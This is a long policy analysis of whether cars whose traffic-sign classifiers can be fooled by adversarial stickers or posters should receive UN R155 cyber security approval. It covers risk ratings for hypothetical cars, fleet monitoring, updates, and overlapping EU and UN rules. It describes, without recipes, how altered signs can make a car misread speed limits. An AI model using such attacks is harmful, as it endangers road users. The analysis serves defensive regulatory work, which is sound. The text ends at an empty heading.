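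The comparison with keys and satellites shows that a car can be approved despite a known weakness. It is less helpful to a manufacturer that has done nothing about signs, because engineers have specific countermeasures for keys and satellite signals. A car can detect that the key is far away by measuring how long its signal takes to arrive, and the European Galileo satellites now broadcast data that a suitable receiver can authenticate. Painted signs have no equivalent countermeasure. The harm also differs, since a relay attack usually leads to the theft of a car, while a false speed limit could kill a pedestrian.

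The comparison with car theft favours the manufacturer on evidence of actual use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade attacks on vehicle AI in four levels, from a weakness shown on an unrelated task to an attack that has affected a vehicle on the road. They place altered traffic signs at the third level because researchers have demonstrated them on a vehicle or similar test rig. The road incidents they list involving vision systems were probably not attacks. An authority can reasonably treat altered signs as less urgent than car theft, but it should not accept a clean record as proof of security. Under the Italian criteria, a testing process fails if the manufacturer assumes security because there have been "no known problems to date".

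Containment is the best argument for approval, but it has to hold for the particular car. The argument is much weaker against a hidden temporary sign than against a false sign.

The argument that vandals could more easily cause a crash by removing a sign is weaker than it sounds, because somebody is likely to report a missing sign sooner than a poster that only cars misread. R155 also requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, even if there are easier ways to cause a crash. The comparison still helps in judging how much danger the classifier adds. If an attack hides a stop sign from the classifier but the driver is attentive, the added danger may be rather small.

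### The case for refusal

One argument for refusing approval is that the manufacturer cannot fix the weakness. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inherent to how the AI functions and "not a bug". (Hamon and Junklewitz are among those colleagues, so this is not independent support for their earlier study.) On this view, the manufacturer has no faulty line of code to correct, so the authority would be approving a defect that will last as long as the car.

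Researchers have also published the attack methods, and one pattern may work on every car with the same software. A poster beside a busy road works on each susceptible car that passes, without further effort by the attacker. Nobody outside the manufacturers has measured how well the proposed mitigations work on production cars. The word "proportionate" also allows a manufacturer to rate its own risk, set its own limit on how much to accept, and then declare its measures adequate.

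The classifier's inherent weakness does not by itself require refusal, because paragraph 7.3.4 requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle type, not to perfect each component. But it undermines the manufacturer's case if the only mitigation is a more robust classifier, because the authority would then have to rely on a component that nobody knows how to make reliable.

The publication of an attack pattern and its reach affect the risk rating more than they affect the approval decision. If nobody has published a pattern that works on the model, the authority has to judge how soon one might appear and whether the manufacturer could react. The risk value does not reflect how many cars one poster can affect, so an assessor could reasonably ask how many cars share the software and how quickly the manufacturer could switch the function off in all of them.

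The lack of measurements is the most serious objection, since insufficient testing is an express ground for refusal. But it applies only to files without measurements. Manufacturers can test the mitigations, so one manufacturer's failure to do so doesn't justify refusing every car with traffic-sign recognition.

The complaint about "proportionate" largely describes practice correctly. Under the Italian criteria, the remaining risk should fall within the manufacturer's own stated tolerance, and a manufacturer may omit a mitigation if the risk is negligible. It must show with reasoned arguments and evidence that its measures are sufficient, rather than simply declare them so. The authority can also set a floor, for example by never accepting a severe impact with medium or high feasibility, whatever the manufacturer's policy. R155 supports this, since each authority is expected to adopt minimum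 performance levels. Without such a floor, the complaint holds, because a manufacturer with a generous policy would pass where one with a stricter policy would fail.

Because the classifier's weakness alone cannot settle whether to grant approval, the decision depends on what the manufacturer has shown about the rest of the car.

### Four files

The three example cars and a fourth, car D, illustrate when a vehicle would be approved or refused. Assume that each vehicle satisfies R155 in every other respect, that cars A, B and C have the mitigations and residual risks already described, and that each manufacturer may retain only risks of 1 or 2. Car D has the same hardware as car B, but its manufacturer's file contains nothing about adversarial signs.

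| File | Evidence on altered signs | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk of 2, with tests of the map check | Approve | The remaining risk is within the limit |
| B, with a driver trial | Risk of 2, with evidence that drivers check before confirming | Approve | The same |
| B, without a driver trial | Risk of 2, assuming that drivers check | Refuse | Insufficient testing |
| C, on all roads | Risk of 4 | Refuse | Risk left unprotected |
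| C, with speed limits only from verified data | Tests showing that no sign can change its speed | Approve | The attack no longer has an effect |
| D | None | Refuse unless the manufacturer completes the assessment | Risk assessment not exhaustive |

Car A is the easiest to approve, but its risk value of 2 depends on the map check. If the manufacturer's tests show that the check has little effect, the value returns to 3, a level of risk that the company's own policy does not allow it to retain.

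Approval of car B depends on the driver trial. A useful trial would mix a few false increases with genuine ones to measure how many drivers confirm the false ones without looking. If most do, the risk value is 3 and the manufacturer has left the car unprotected against a risk. R155 does not set an acceptable share of mistaken confirmations, so the manufacturer has to propose one and the authority has to judge it. Instead of running the trial, the manufacturer could disconnect the speed control and apply again.

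The manufacturer of car C might respond to a refusal by raising its own limit to accept a risk of 4. An authority with its own minimum standard would still refuse. Otherwise, the authority would have to rely on the plain wording of paragraph 7.3.4 and argue that a car is not protected if a hidden sign can make it drive through roadworks at full speed. That argument should succeed, since the impact is a worker's death and no driver is watching the road.

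Restricting car C's routes lowers the risk only to 3, which is still too high under the company's policy. Approval becomes reasonable once the car also takes speed limits only from verified data instead of signs. The authority would then need evidence about the data and the route restrictions, and would hardly need to consider the classifier.

Car D's file is the most awkward to assess. The manufacturer identified no risk from altered signs, so it chose no mitigation, ran no test and gave the authority no high rating to sample. The file is therefore consistent, and an assessor who checks only for consistency will find nothing wrong.

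The assessor should first ask the manufacturer about altered signs. If the manufacturer produces an analysis, the authority can judge the car as it would judge car B. If the manufacturer covered deliberate attacks in its safety work under ISO 21448, the authority should assess the content of that work, regardless of which standard it was filed under. If the manufacturer replies that altered signs are not a cyber security matter, the authority should refuse approval.

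Refusing car D would be open to challenge, because the refusal would rest on the catch-all for "any other relevant risk" rather than a clear entry in Annex 5. An authority that reads "cyber threat" more narrowly could approve car D. If it also refused car B for lack of a driver trial, it would treat the manufacturer that disclosed the problem worse than the one that left it out, which could discourage other manufacturers from disclosing such problems.

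### How authorities may differ

Two authorities could reach different decisions on the same file. Countries in the UN agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that expects difficulty with one authority may be able to apply to another.

Paragraph 5.3 of R155 is supposed to limit differences in how authorities assess. At least 14 days before granting its first R155 approval, an authority must upload its assessment methods and criteria to DETA, a secure database for approval authorities. The upload must be detailed enough for others to understand the minimum performance level for each requirement. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the first authority cannot take their comments into account, it and the authorities that commented seek clarification under the UN agreement. The working party responsible for R155 then agrees on a common interpretation that all authorities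 must follow.

Authorities also upload each approval and its supporting documents within 14 days of granting it. Other countries may review them and raise disagreements, which the working party helps settle.

This system is sensible for comparing general methods, but it could easily miss a risk assessment that leaves out adversarial signs. An authority has to share its criteria only before its first approval and whenever it changes them, and it can describe how it judges a risk assessment without mentioning any particular threat. To notice the omission, someone at another authority would have to open the documents for a particular car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 23 authorities have uploaded about 153,300 approvals to DETA across all UN regulations.

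The public sees much less. *RDW Guideline No 027* (RDW, 2025) describes how the Dutch authority designates technical services for R155, but a technical service has to request the document that contains the detailed requirements. The Vehicle Certification Agency says on its website that R155 is audit-based and that its assessors interview people at the manufacturer, but it does not give criteria for a pass.

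Italy has published more detailed criteria. Under version 1.0, from July 2022, assessors score a vehicle type 2, 1 or 0 on each of eight requirements. The vehicle type fails if any score is 0 or the average is below 1.7, so it needs at least 14 of the 16 points and can score 1 on no more than two requirements. Scores of 1 for risk assessment, mitigations and testing would therefore fail it, even with full marks for everything else. A management system with a middling score can pass with reservations and have a second audit, but a vehicle type can only pass or fail.

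These scores are less exact than they look. They cover the whole vehicle, so the handling of adversarial signs is a small part of each. The ministry lists conditions under which most management-system requirements count as fulfilled or unfulfilled, but it has no such lists for the vehicle type. One assessor might give car D's risk assessment a 0, which fails the car outright. Another might give it a 2 because it covers everything in Annex 5, and the car could then pass.

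*Cyber Security Approval Criteria* proposes making R155 assessments more uniform by borrowing from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Under that standard, evaluators test whether a product withstands an attacker of a stated strength. A similar rule for cars might require that no attack scoring below a certain number of points for difficulty can cause severe harm. Authorities would still disagree about the points, but they would be applying the same criterion.

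So far, authorities have argued more about who should do the assessment than about what is sufficient for approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the outstanding issue at their 2022 workshops was when to accept another country's CSMS certificate. A 2023 addition to the interpretation document confirmed that they may accept one, and in 2026 Germany proposed that one authority should handle both the certificate and the vehicle approval.

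### Whether any authority has raised adversarial signs

There appears to be no public record of an approval authority raising adversarial signs in an R155 decision, whether to approve a vehicle, refuse one or ask for more tests. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because the manufacturer's file is confidential, approvals go into a restricted database, and manufacturers have no reason to publish awkward questions they receive.

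Governments have discussed related issues in the UN's informal group on AI. The group began with a 2025 proposal from the United Kingdom and Germany. They warned that approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI: Proposal to Establish an Informal Working Group*. In February 2026 Germany submitted a paper on potential challenges for type approval, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic*. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that in June 2026 France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" in the risk table of the group's draft guidance. That category would include an altered sign, but France was commenting on the guidance, not on the approval of a particular car.

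In June 2026 the AI informal group asked for until June 2027 to deliver its reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI Informal Group Status Report to WP.29*. The separate group that looks after R155 reported in September 2026 that it was working on vehicles built in several stages, approval-authority arrangements, component approvals and software identification. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed Changes to GRVA/2026/27* reproduces that list, which does not include machine learning. An assessor who receives car D's file before the guidance arrives will have to think of the question without help from either group.

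## Duties after approval

UNECE makes the manufacturer responsible for a car's cyber security until the last vehicle of its type is off the road, which may be twenty years after approval. A classifier that resists every known pattern at approval may face patterns that researchers develop fifteen years later.

### Monitoring, response and reporting

The manufacturer's management system must include processes to monitor for and respond to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to check whether existing measures still work against new threats (paragraph 7.2.2.2(g)). The monitoring must be continual, cover cars after their first registration, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs (7.2.2.4). The cars must support this monitoring and provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks (7.3.7).

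Under the Italian ministry's criteria, the monitoring process fails if the manufacturer has no sources of threat intelligence, no monitoring staff, or staff without the right specialist skills. For a classifier, those skills should include reading machine-learning papers. The ministry also mentions social media as a source, which is useful here because drivers post pictures of dashboards showing obviously wrong speed limits.

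If a threat requires a response, the manufacturer must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe" (7.2.2.3). R155 does not specify a number of days. Under the Italian criteria, the manufacturer should classify the threat, set a deadline based on that classification, and be able to justify the deadline. The deadlines should cover both choosing a response and carrying it out.

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report its monitoring results, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that its mitigations are still effective (7.4.1). For a classifier, this confirmation means little unless the manufacturer has tested the car against adversarial patterns published since the last report.

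The authority or technical service must check the report and, if necessary, require the manufacturer to remedy a measure that no longer works (7.4.2). If the reporting or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate. Under paragraph 6.11, this counts as a modification of every approval that relies on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw those approvals too. Because one certificate can cover everything a manufacturer builds, an authority is unlikely to withdraw it over one misread sign. It could more easily require a remedy for the affected type or withdraw that type's approval under paragraph 10.1. R155 has no procedure for recalling cars already sold.

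It is also unclear who should receive the report when one country issued the certificate and another approved the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the five governments that want one authority to do both say this would, among other things, clarify reporting obligations.

### A new pattern, from paper to update

Car B controls its own speed while a driver supervises. Suppose researchers publish a file that anyone can print as a sticker, and the sticker makes car B read a temporary 50 sign as 100 throughout its approach. The sign stands at roadworks on a road with a mapped limit of 100, so the false reading agrees with the map and passes the map check. Car B is already travelling at 100, so it doesn't ask the driver to confirm an increase either.

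Clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 divides the manufacturer's work into monitoring, event evaluation, vulnerability analysis and vulnerability management. Monitoring includes triage, in which staff compare incoming information with criteria they set beforehand. A paper reporting a test on a production car should pass triage even if it does not name the car. The engineers then have to print the sticker described in the paper and drive past it, which might take an afternoon. In this example, the sticker fools car B in nine runs out of ten.

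The engineers now know of a working attack path and must rate it again. A layman can copy the published sticker in a day, so car B's risk value rises from 2 to 3, above the level the company's policy allows it to retain.

Retraining will take weeks, so the manufacturer needs an interim measure. The Italian criteria allow a management system to provide for disconnecting non-mandatory functions, so the manufacturer could switch off sign reading in every car B and tell drivers to watch the signs themselves. This would stop the attack, but drivers would also lose help with genuine signs, even though the sticker may never have been put up outside a test track. The criteria also allow justified exceptions, so the manufacturer could instead leave the function on and document a temporary exception to its risk limit. Either choice is defensible while no attacks have been reported and a new network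 is due in a few weeks, but an exception lasting a year would not be.

The developers then generate many versions of the sticker's pattern, add them to the training images and retrain the network. The new network may resist this sticker and similar ones but remain vulnerable to others, so an attacker might need only a few more tries to find one that works.

The published sticker is the least informative test of the retrained network, because the developers trained the network on it. The manufacturer should also test the network on new patterns designed against it and on ordinary signs, since robust training can make a network worse at reading ordinary signs.

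Finally, the manufacturer sends the update over the air. According to the certification company UL, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails. Here, that would restore the vulnerable network, so sign reading should stay off in those cars until the update succeeds.

Drivers may also postpone an update. Suppose the manufacturer sets itself a 60-day deadline and releases the update on day 56. If a third of 300,000 cars have installed it by day 60, 200,000 still have the old network. R155 does not specify whether releasing an update is enough to meet the deadline. The better reading is that release alone is not enough, because an update does not protect a car that has not installed it. Those 200,000 cars are protected in the meantime only if the manufacturer chose the interim switch-off rather than the exception.

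### Whether a retrained network is a modification

Under paragraph 8.1, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's "technical performance with respect to cybersecurity", the documentation R155 requires, or both. The authority may decide that the existing approval still covers the car, or it may assess the change and ask for another test report. In Italy, the technical service makes this choice. The result is a revision of the approval if the service only needs to review documents, and an extension if it needs further assessment and on-site tests.

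The retrained network in car B clearly requires notice, because the manufacturer changed it to improve its resistance to attack. It is less clear whether routine retraining requires notice. Training a network to recognize a new type of sign changes weights throughout it, so an attack pattern that used to fail may now work, even if the team sees no connection with cyber security. The test results in the approval file also come from the old network. On a strict reading, the manufacturer would therefore have to give notice each time it retrains.

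That would be a heavy burden for a company that retrains every month. The authority and the manufacturer could agree in advance on a fixed set of attack tests. If a new version passes them, the authority could normally accept it under the existing approval. The manufacturer would have to renew the tests regularly, or its developers would end up training the network to pass them.

Switching off sign reading is also a modification, unless the approved file already describes the switch and the conditions for using it. Including this description in the original file would save time in an emergency.

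A separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates and the system a manufacturer uses to manage them. The manufacturer must assess whether each update, including one installed in a workshop, affects an existing approval or requires an extension, as the software company itemis explains. The regulation uses an identifier called an RXSWIN to show which approved software a system contains. Each identifier is tied to a particular UN regulation. For example, the identifier for steering software begins with RX79, after Regulation No. 79.

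R155 does not yet provide for a software identifier (RXSWIN). GlobalAutoRegs records that in April 2026 the UN's cyber security group chose an option for applying RXSWIN across UN regulations but left R155 in square brackets, meaning that its inclusion was still undecided. For now, retraining a sign classifier may not change any RXSWIN unless the classifier serves a function that another UN regulation covers. The manufacturer would still have to assess the update under R156, but an inspector could not rely on the RXSWIN to tell the old network from the new one.

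Registered cars raise another problem, because approval law covers the type while registration law covers the individual car. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed as an open point the need to harmonise national and regional laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect their approval. A May 2026 proposal would let manufacturers seek new approvals that distinguish the software in registered cars from that in new cars. This would help once new cars have a different camera and no longer use the older cars' network.

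### Why a misread sign leaves so little evidence

Unlike an intrusion, an adversarial sign leaves nothing unusual in the log, so an investigator needs the image to tell it from a genuine sign.

Storing every image is impractical. A car that takes 30 images a second and spends four seconds approaching each sign takes 120 images per sign. At 300 kilobytes each, the images from 200 signs a day would fill about 7 gigabytes. Saving only the area inside the detector's box, at 64 by 64 pixels, would take about 0.3 gigabytes and leave out most faces and number plates. But if someone hides a sign from the detector, there is no box to save. A circular buffer of full images would cover that case if something prompted the car to save the buffer's contents.

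Privacy rules limit what the manufacturer can collect. Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires monitoring to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent. (It cites paragraph 1.3, but in the current text the privacy clause is 1.2, and 1.3 concerns replacement parts.) A list of signs with times and places shows where someone has driven. If many owners refuse consent, the manufacturer must still monitor the type, but with data from fewer cars.

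Some reporting rules are also written for intrusions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on what manufacturers of automated driving systems should report. The proposal would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cyber security threat identified to such an electronic control unit (ECU). The new wording suits altered signs much better, because they do not compromise anything inside the car.

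### What many cars could reveal together

A manufacturer that collects readings from its whole fleet could notice patterns that no single car can. Each signal also has innocent explanations.

| Signal at one place | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many cars disagree with the map | Someone has altered a sign or put up a poster | Roadworks, a new limit or an error in the map |
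| Cars stop reporting a sign they used to read | Someone has hidden it from the classifier | A branch, a parked lorry or a removed sign |
| Cars with different networks read the same sign differently | The pattern suits only one network | One network is better at reading worn signs |
| Drivers brake just after the car accepts a higher limit | The limit is false | A bend or heavy traffic |

If ordinary errors make 2 per cent of readings disagree with the map, independently of each other, the chance that three cars in a row disagree at the same place is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A fleet that reads 10 million signs a day would still produce about 80 false alarms a day. Requiring five cars in a row would reduce this to about one a month, but five cars would have passed the poster before anyone knew. On a quiet road where two of the manufacturer's cars pass each day, the alarm would come on the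 third day.

In practice there would be far more false alarms, because errors are not independent. If the map is out of date, every car that reads the sign correctly will disagree with it. Comparing readings from two different networks would raise fewer false alarms, since both should read a genuine new limit correctly, while an adversarial pattern often fools only one. A manufacturer with a single network would need readings from another company's cars to do this.

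In the roadworks example, where the false limit matches the map, the manufacturer's only clues might be that another network reads 50 there or that drivers keep braking. A poster on the back of a van would also escape detection because it never stays in one place, as would one that the attacker takes down after an hour.

None of these comparisons requires an image. To protect the driver's privacy, the car could send the location, the reading and the software version without identifying itself. But someone has to look at the sign to confirm an attack. The highway authority could send an inspector and remove a sticker the same day, long before a retrained network was ready. R155 requires the manufacturer to report to the approval authority or technical service, but not to the highway authority.

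### How manufacturers have received researchers' reports

Little is public about how manufacturers respond when researchers contact them. Wang and colleagues shared their results with the makers of all four cars they tested, including the one that failed. They withheld the cars' names to protect the companies and do not report any reply or fix. The best-known public response is still Mobileye's reply to the electrical-tape test in 2020.

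When researchers do not name the brand of car they tested, the manufacturer should identify the affected approval in its annual report to the authority. The report must cover the outcome of all the manufacturer's monitoring, including vulnerabilities, even though the manufacturer might argue that researchers testing their own car have not carried out a "new cyber-attack". An authority could ask every manufacturer whether any researcher has contacted it since the last report.

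Manufacturers may not have long to respond. Ma and colleagues plan to release the complete source code for their DiffSign posters and all the examples they generated. The release will help other researchers test defences, but any manufacturer whose car misreads one of the posters would have to rate the attack again, even if the researchers had not contacted it.

### How long the duties can last

The VDA, the association of German carmakers and suppliers, argues in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025) that manufacturers cannot in practice provide cybersecurity support for cars until the last one is off the road. They have to choose the hardware before they know what it will need to withstand future attacks. Suppliers of tools and standard software offer support only for a limited time, and keeping old development tools running ties up scarce specialists. ISO/SAE 21434 provides for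 an end of cybersecurity support.

The VDA wants R155 also to let each manufacturer set a date when support ends for a vehicle type or for parts of it. Parts that affect driving could have a different support period from online services. After that date, the manufacturer would only have to follow up problems passively, as part of its general duty to observe its products. The VDA compares this with a draft standard for agricultural machinery, under which manufacturers "shall" monitor for events until support ends and "may" do so afterwards.

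The argument is convincing for retraining, because a manufacturer might need the original images, training software and camera hardware to retrain a 2026 network in 2041, and the old processor might be too slow for a more robust network. The argument is weaker for monitoring, because reading new papers and testing a pattern on an old car takes few people. The manufacturer could also switch off sign reading in old cars if it had planned for this and the function was not mandatory. The Italian criteria already let a management system include procedures for ending support.

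Switching off a classifier still requires its manufacturer to be in business. In May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what legal basis there is for duties that continue after production ends, and which authority they concern. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*, Germany also asked about the safety of vehicles whose manufacturer has ceased operations. If a pattern that fools those vehicles' classifiers appeared, R155 would not oblige anyone else to retrain the classifiers or switch them off.

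## Other rules that apply to the same function

Besides R155, the EU's rules on speed assistance, two UN regulations on assisted and automated driving, and the EU's AI Act also bear on how a car reads road signs. If any of them set a minimum for resistance to altered signs, an R155 assessor could use it instead of relying on each manufacturer's own limit.

| Rule | Example cars it reaches | Status in December 2026 |
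|---|---|---|
| EU intelligent speed assistance rules | A, B, and C if a person can also drive it | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | B, if it also steers | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | C | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | None directly | Requirements for high-risk AI in products apply from August 2028 |

### Intelligent speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the driver the speed limit and either warns the driver when the car exceeds it or limits the car's speed. EU law requires ISA on new cars, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* sets out how well it must work. If car A were sold new in the EU, it would therefore need a warning or speed control as well as its display.

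The system must recognise a numerical speed-limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. To test this, the technical service chooses at least three different signs and puts them where the car's map has none, and the system must get every one right. A system that misreads one sign in five would still pass a three-sign test about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51.

A longer test on public roads is more demanding. Over 400 kilometres, at least 15 per cent of them in darkness, the system must have the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance and 80 per cent of the distance on each of three kinds of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar.

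These pass marks do not cover altered signs. The requirements apply only to signs that have the standard design, are not covered, and show no significant damage that materially affects their appearance. The Commission gives vandalism as an example of such damage. A manufacturer could argue, probably correctly, that the requirements do not apply to a sign with stickers on it. An assessor might reply that a faint pattern is not "significant damage" if drivers hardly notice it, but the sign would still not have the standard design.

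The road test would count a poster that the system mistakes for a sign as an error only if there were such a poster on the route. Even then, a false limit that stayed in force for two kilometres would lower the result by only half a percentage point. An average over distance is a fair measure of ordinary mistakes but a poor measure of an attack, because the attacker chooses where the mistake happens.

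The regulation requires the manufacturer to explain in confidence how it protects the system against "simple unauthorised modification", for example by an owner who wants to stop the warnings. This requirement covers tampering with the equipment in the car but not with the signs.

ISA also does limited harm when it misreads a sign, because its speed control can only limit or reduce the car's speed. If it reads an altered 30 sign as 80, the driver loses a safeguard, but ISA does not accelerate the car. If it reads a false low limit, it may slow the car at no more than 3 metres per second squared, and the driver can override it with the accelerator. Car B's acceleration comes from its cruise control, which ISA does not require.

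The ISA rules restrict which defences a manufacturer can use under R155. The three-sign test is meant to show that the system recognises temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, so a system that always follows the map over the camera would fail it. A system that always uses the lower of the two limits would also fail if the technical service put up a sign with a higher limit than the mapped one. Car A might also have difficulty, because it marks a limit as uncertain when the camera and map disagree, and the ISA rules use a question mark for limits that the system is assuming.

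These tests concern the speed limit that the system displays. They do not require cruise control to accelerate to that limit, so a manufacturer could display the value on the sign and still stop the car from accelerating beyond the mapped limit. This is another reason to prefer defences that limit the car's response.

The 90 per cent figure also constrains any retraining, since the manufacturer must maintain that performance for at least 14 years after it builds the car. Some published defences against altered signs sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary ones, so a manufacturer that adopted one could improve its R155 file but fail the ISA requirement.

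### Driver control assistance: Regulation No. 171

UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer the vehicle and control its speed while the driver supervises. If such a system adjusts the speed to road signs, a misread sign can make it set the wrong speed.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, has technical sections on general specifications, individual features, monitoring, validation, system information and software identification. None is devoted to cyber security, so protection against a deliberately altered sign depends mainly on R155, which applies to the same car. R171 does not appear to set a success rate for reading signs, altered or not.

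The section on software identification could still help an R155 assessor, because retraining a network used by an R171-approved system may change the system's R171 software identifier.

Amendments proposed in April 2026 would change the provisions on system boundaries and on detecting a disengaged driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The change on disengaged drivers matters for car B because its low risk rating depends on an attentive driver, but it would not replace the driver trial.

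### Automated driving: Regulation No. 185

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, voted for UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) on 24 June 2026, but the regulation is not yet law. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and notified governments on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Governments have six months from the notification to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the UN agreement object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force "roughly one month" after the vote, which does not fit the terms of the notification.

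R185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, as GlobalAutoRegs lists them. It would apply to car C. The manufacturer needs two main things:

- a safety management system, meaning audited processes for the whole life of the automated driving system, much as the CSMS provides for cyber security
- a safety case, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely do all of the driving.

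A safety case for car C might include the claim that the car keeps to the speed limit wherever it operates. The manufacturer would have to support that claim with others, for example that the speed-limit data are correct, the car detects temporary limits, and it slows down when its sources conflict. Each would need evidence from simulation, a test track or real roads. If a poster can make car C read 30 as 80, the argument fails unless something else in the car prevents the harm.

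The drafts contain no figure that an R155 assessor could use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

R185 does offer a useful standard, since UN News reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. A car that speeds up because of an adversarial sign has driven worse than a competent driver would have at that spot. A manufacturer could answer that the comparison applies to driving as a whole, and that a car that never gets tired or distracted may be safer overall even if it occasionally misreads a poster. That argument is somewhat persuasive for accidental errors, but less so for a weakness that someone can exploit at will, for example outside a school.

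R185 appears to leave cyber security mostly to R155. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists topics such as driving performance, users, safety management and test environments. Cyber security does come up in the proposals on what manufacturers should report. An assessor of the safety case could still ask about altered signs, because a claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk is incomplete if it assumes every sign is genuine.

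Governments are already working on gaps in the text. In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the text's requirements have no matching provision on how to assess them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the subject of end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a system might not produce a separate sign reading, so software would have nothing to compare with a map, and a technical service could not feed in a false speed limit to test the rest of the car. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering specific requirements.

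### How the AI Act reaches vehicles

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions adversarial examples, which Article 15 lists among the attacks that providers of high-risk AI systems should take measures against. The article also requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ from those seen in training. A sign classifier needs adversarial robustness to handle a sticker designed to mislead it, and non-adversarial robustness to handle unusual snow. Article 15 of the Act covers both, whereas the vehicle standards cover the sticker in ISO/SAE 21434 and the snow in ISO 21448.

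Article 15 of the AI Act does not define the "appropriate" level, but the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A benchmark for printed attacks on sign readers would be useful to R155 assessors even if the Act never applied to cars.

The EU AI Act mostly does not apply to traffic-sign classifiers in vehicles. The EU's vehicle type-approval laws are in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in products under those laws. The amending law published on EUR-Lex gives the current list: Article 6(1), on which systems are high-risk; Article 60a, on testing; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. The list does not include Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A sign classifier can therefore count as high-risk without having to meet the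 requirements for high-risk systems.

Those requirements are supposed to reach vehicles through later vehicle legislation. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account for safety components when it adopts implementing acts under Article 11(2) of the general safety regulation. Article 11 concerns automated vehicles, so this duty could help with car C. The ISA rules are a delegated act, so revising them would not trigger it. According to SpringLex (2024), Article 107 creates a similar duty for some delegated acts under Regulation 2018/858, the main type-approval law, but the ISA rules supplement a different law.

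"Taken into account" is also a weak instruction. The Commission could consider Article 15 and decide that R155 already does enough.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act and kept the exception for vehicles. According to its recitals, the laws in Section B will incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". For machinery, which the Omnibus moved into the same section, the Commission must adopt acts that apply by 2 August 2028, but there is no such deadline for vehicles. For products that the Act covers directly, the high-risk requirements also apply from 2 August 2028.

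The duties to take Article 15 into account apply only to safety components, and the Omnibus narrowed the definition of that term. AI used solely for convenience or for user assistance unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker of car A might describe its display as user assistance, but that would be hard to maintain if the same reading fed the ISA warning, which is meant to reduce speeding. The argument would be even harder to make for cars B and C.

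A new provision may be more useful in practice. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, member states may allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether the AI meets Articles 8 to 15. A country that does so must adopt a framework for the tests, and its road and other infrastructure authorities must cooperate. A manufacturer could use such a framework to test cars driving past altered signs at normal speed, at night and in rain, conditions that the published tests on production cars largely left out. The organisers would have to close the road or make sure that no other car could misread the signs.

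### ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN group on AI

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained components. Under it, developers define robustness for their own application and support it with evidence in a safety argument. For a sign classifier, they could state which changes in light, dirt or viewing angle the network must tolerate, then test it under those changes.

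That would improve the evidence in an R155 file, because most files would otherwise state no set of changes. But the developer still chooses the set and the target. ISO/PAS 8800 is also a safety standard, so a team could leave out deliberate attacks for the same reason it leaves them out under ISO 21448.

The UN's informal group on AI is drawing on ISO/PAS 8800, R155 and R156 (the software update regulation) for a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the August 2026 version). GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the May draft, which sorts risks into six categories. Several apply to altered signs, including lack of robustness in the model and insufficient test coverage. The draft gives examples of how manufacturers might manage each risk.

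Examples of good practice are not requirements. When WP.29 set up the group in 2025, the EU's representative insisted that its work should not prejudge whether governments later draft binding rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an early draft also noted that current regulations may need evaluation to deal with AI-specific testing and updating.

WP.29 has given the group the extra time it asked for, until June 2027. Working documents are due 12 weeks before a session, as GlobalAutoRegs notes in its summary of the July 2026 meeting, so the text has to be ready around the end of March. At that meeting the experts were still discussing the structure of the draft.

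### The Dutch proposal

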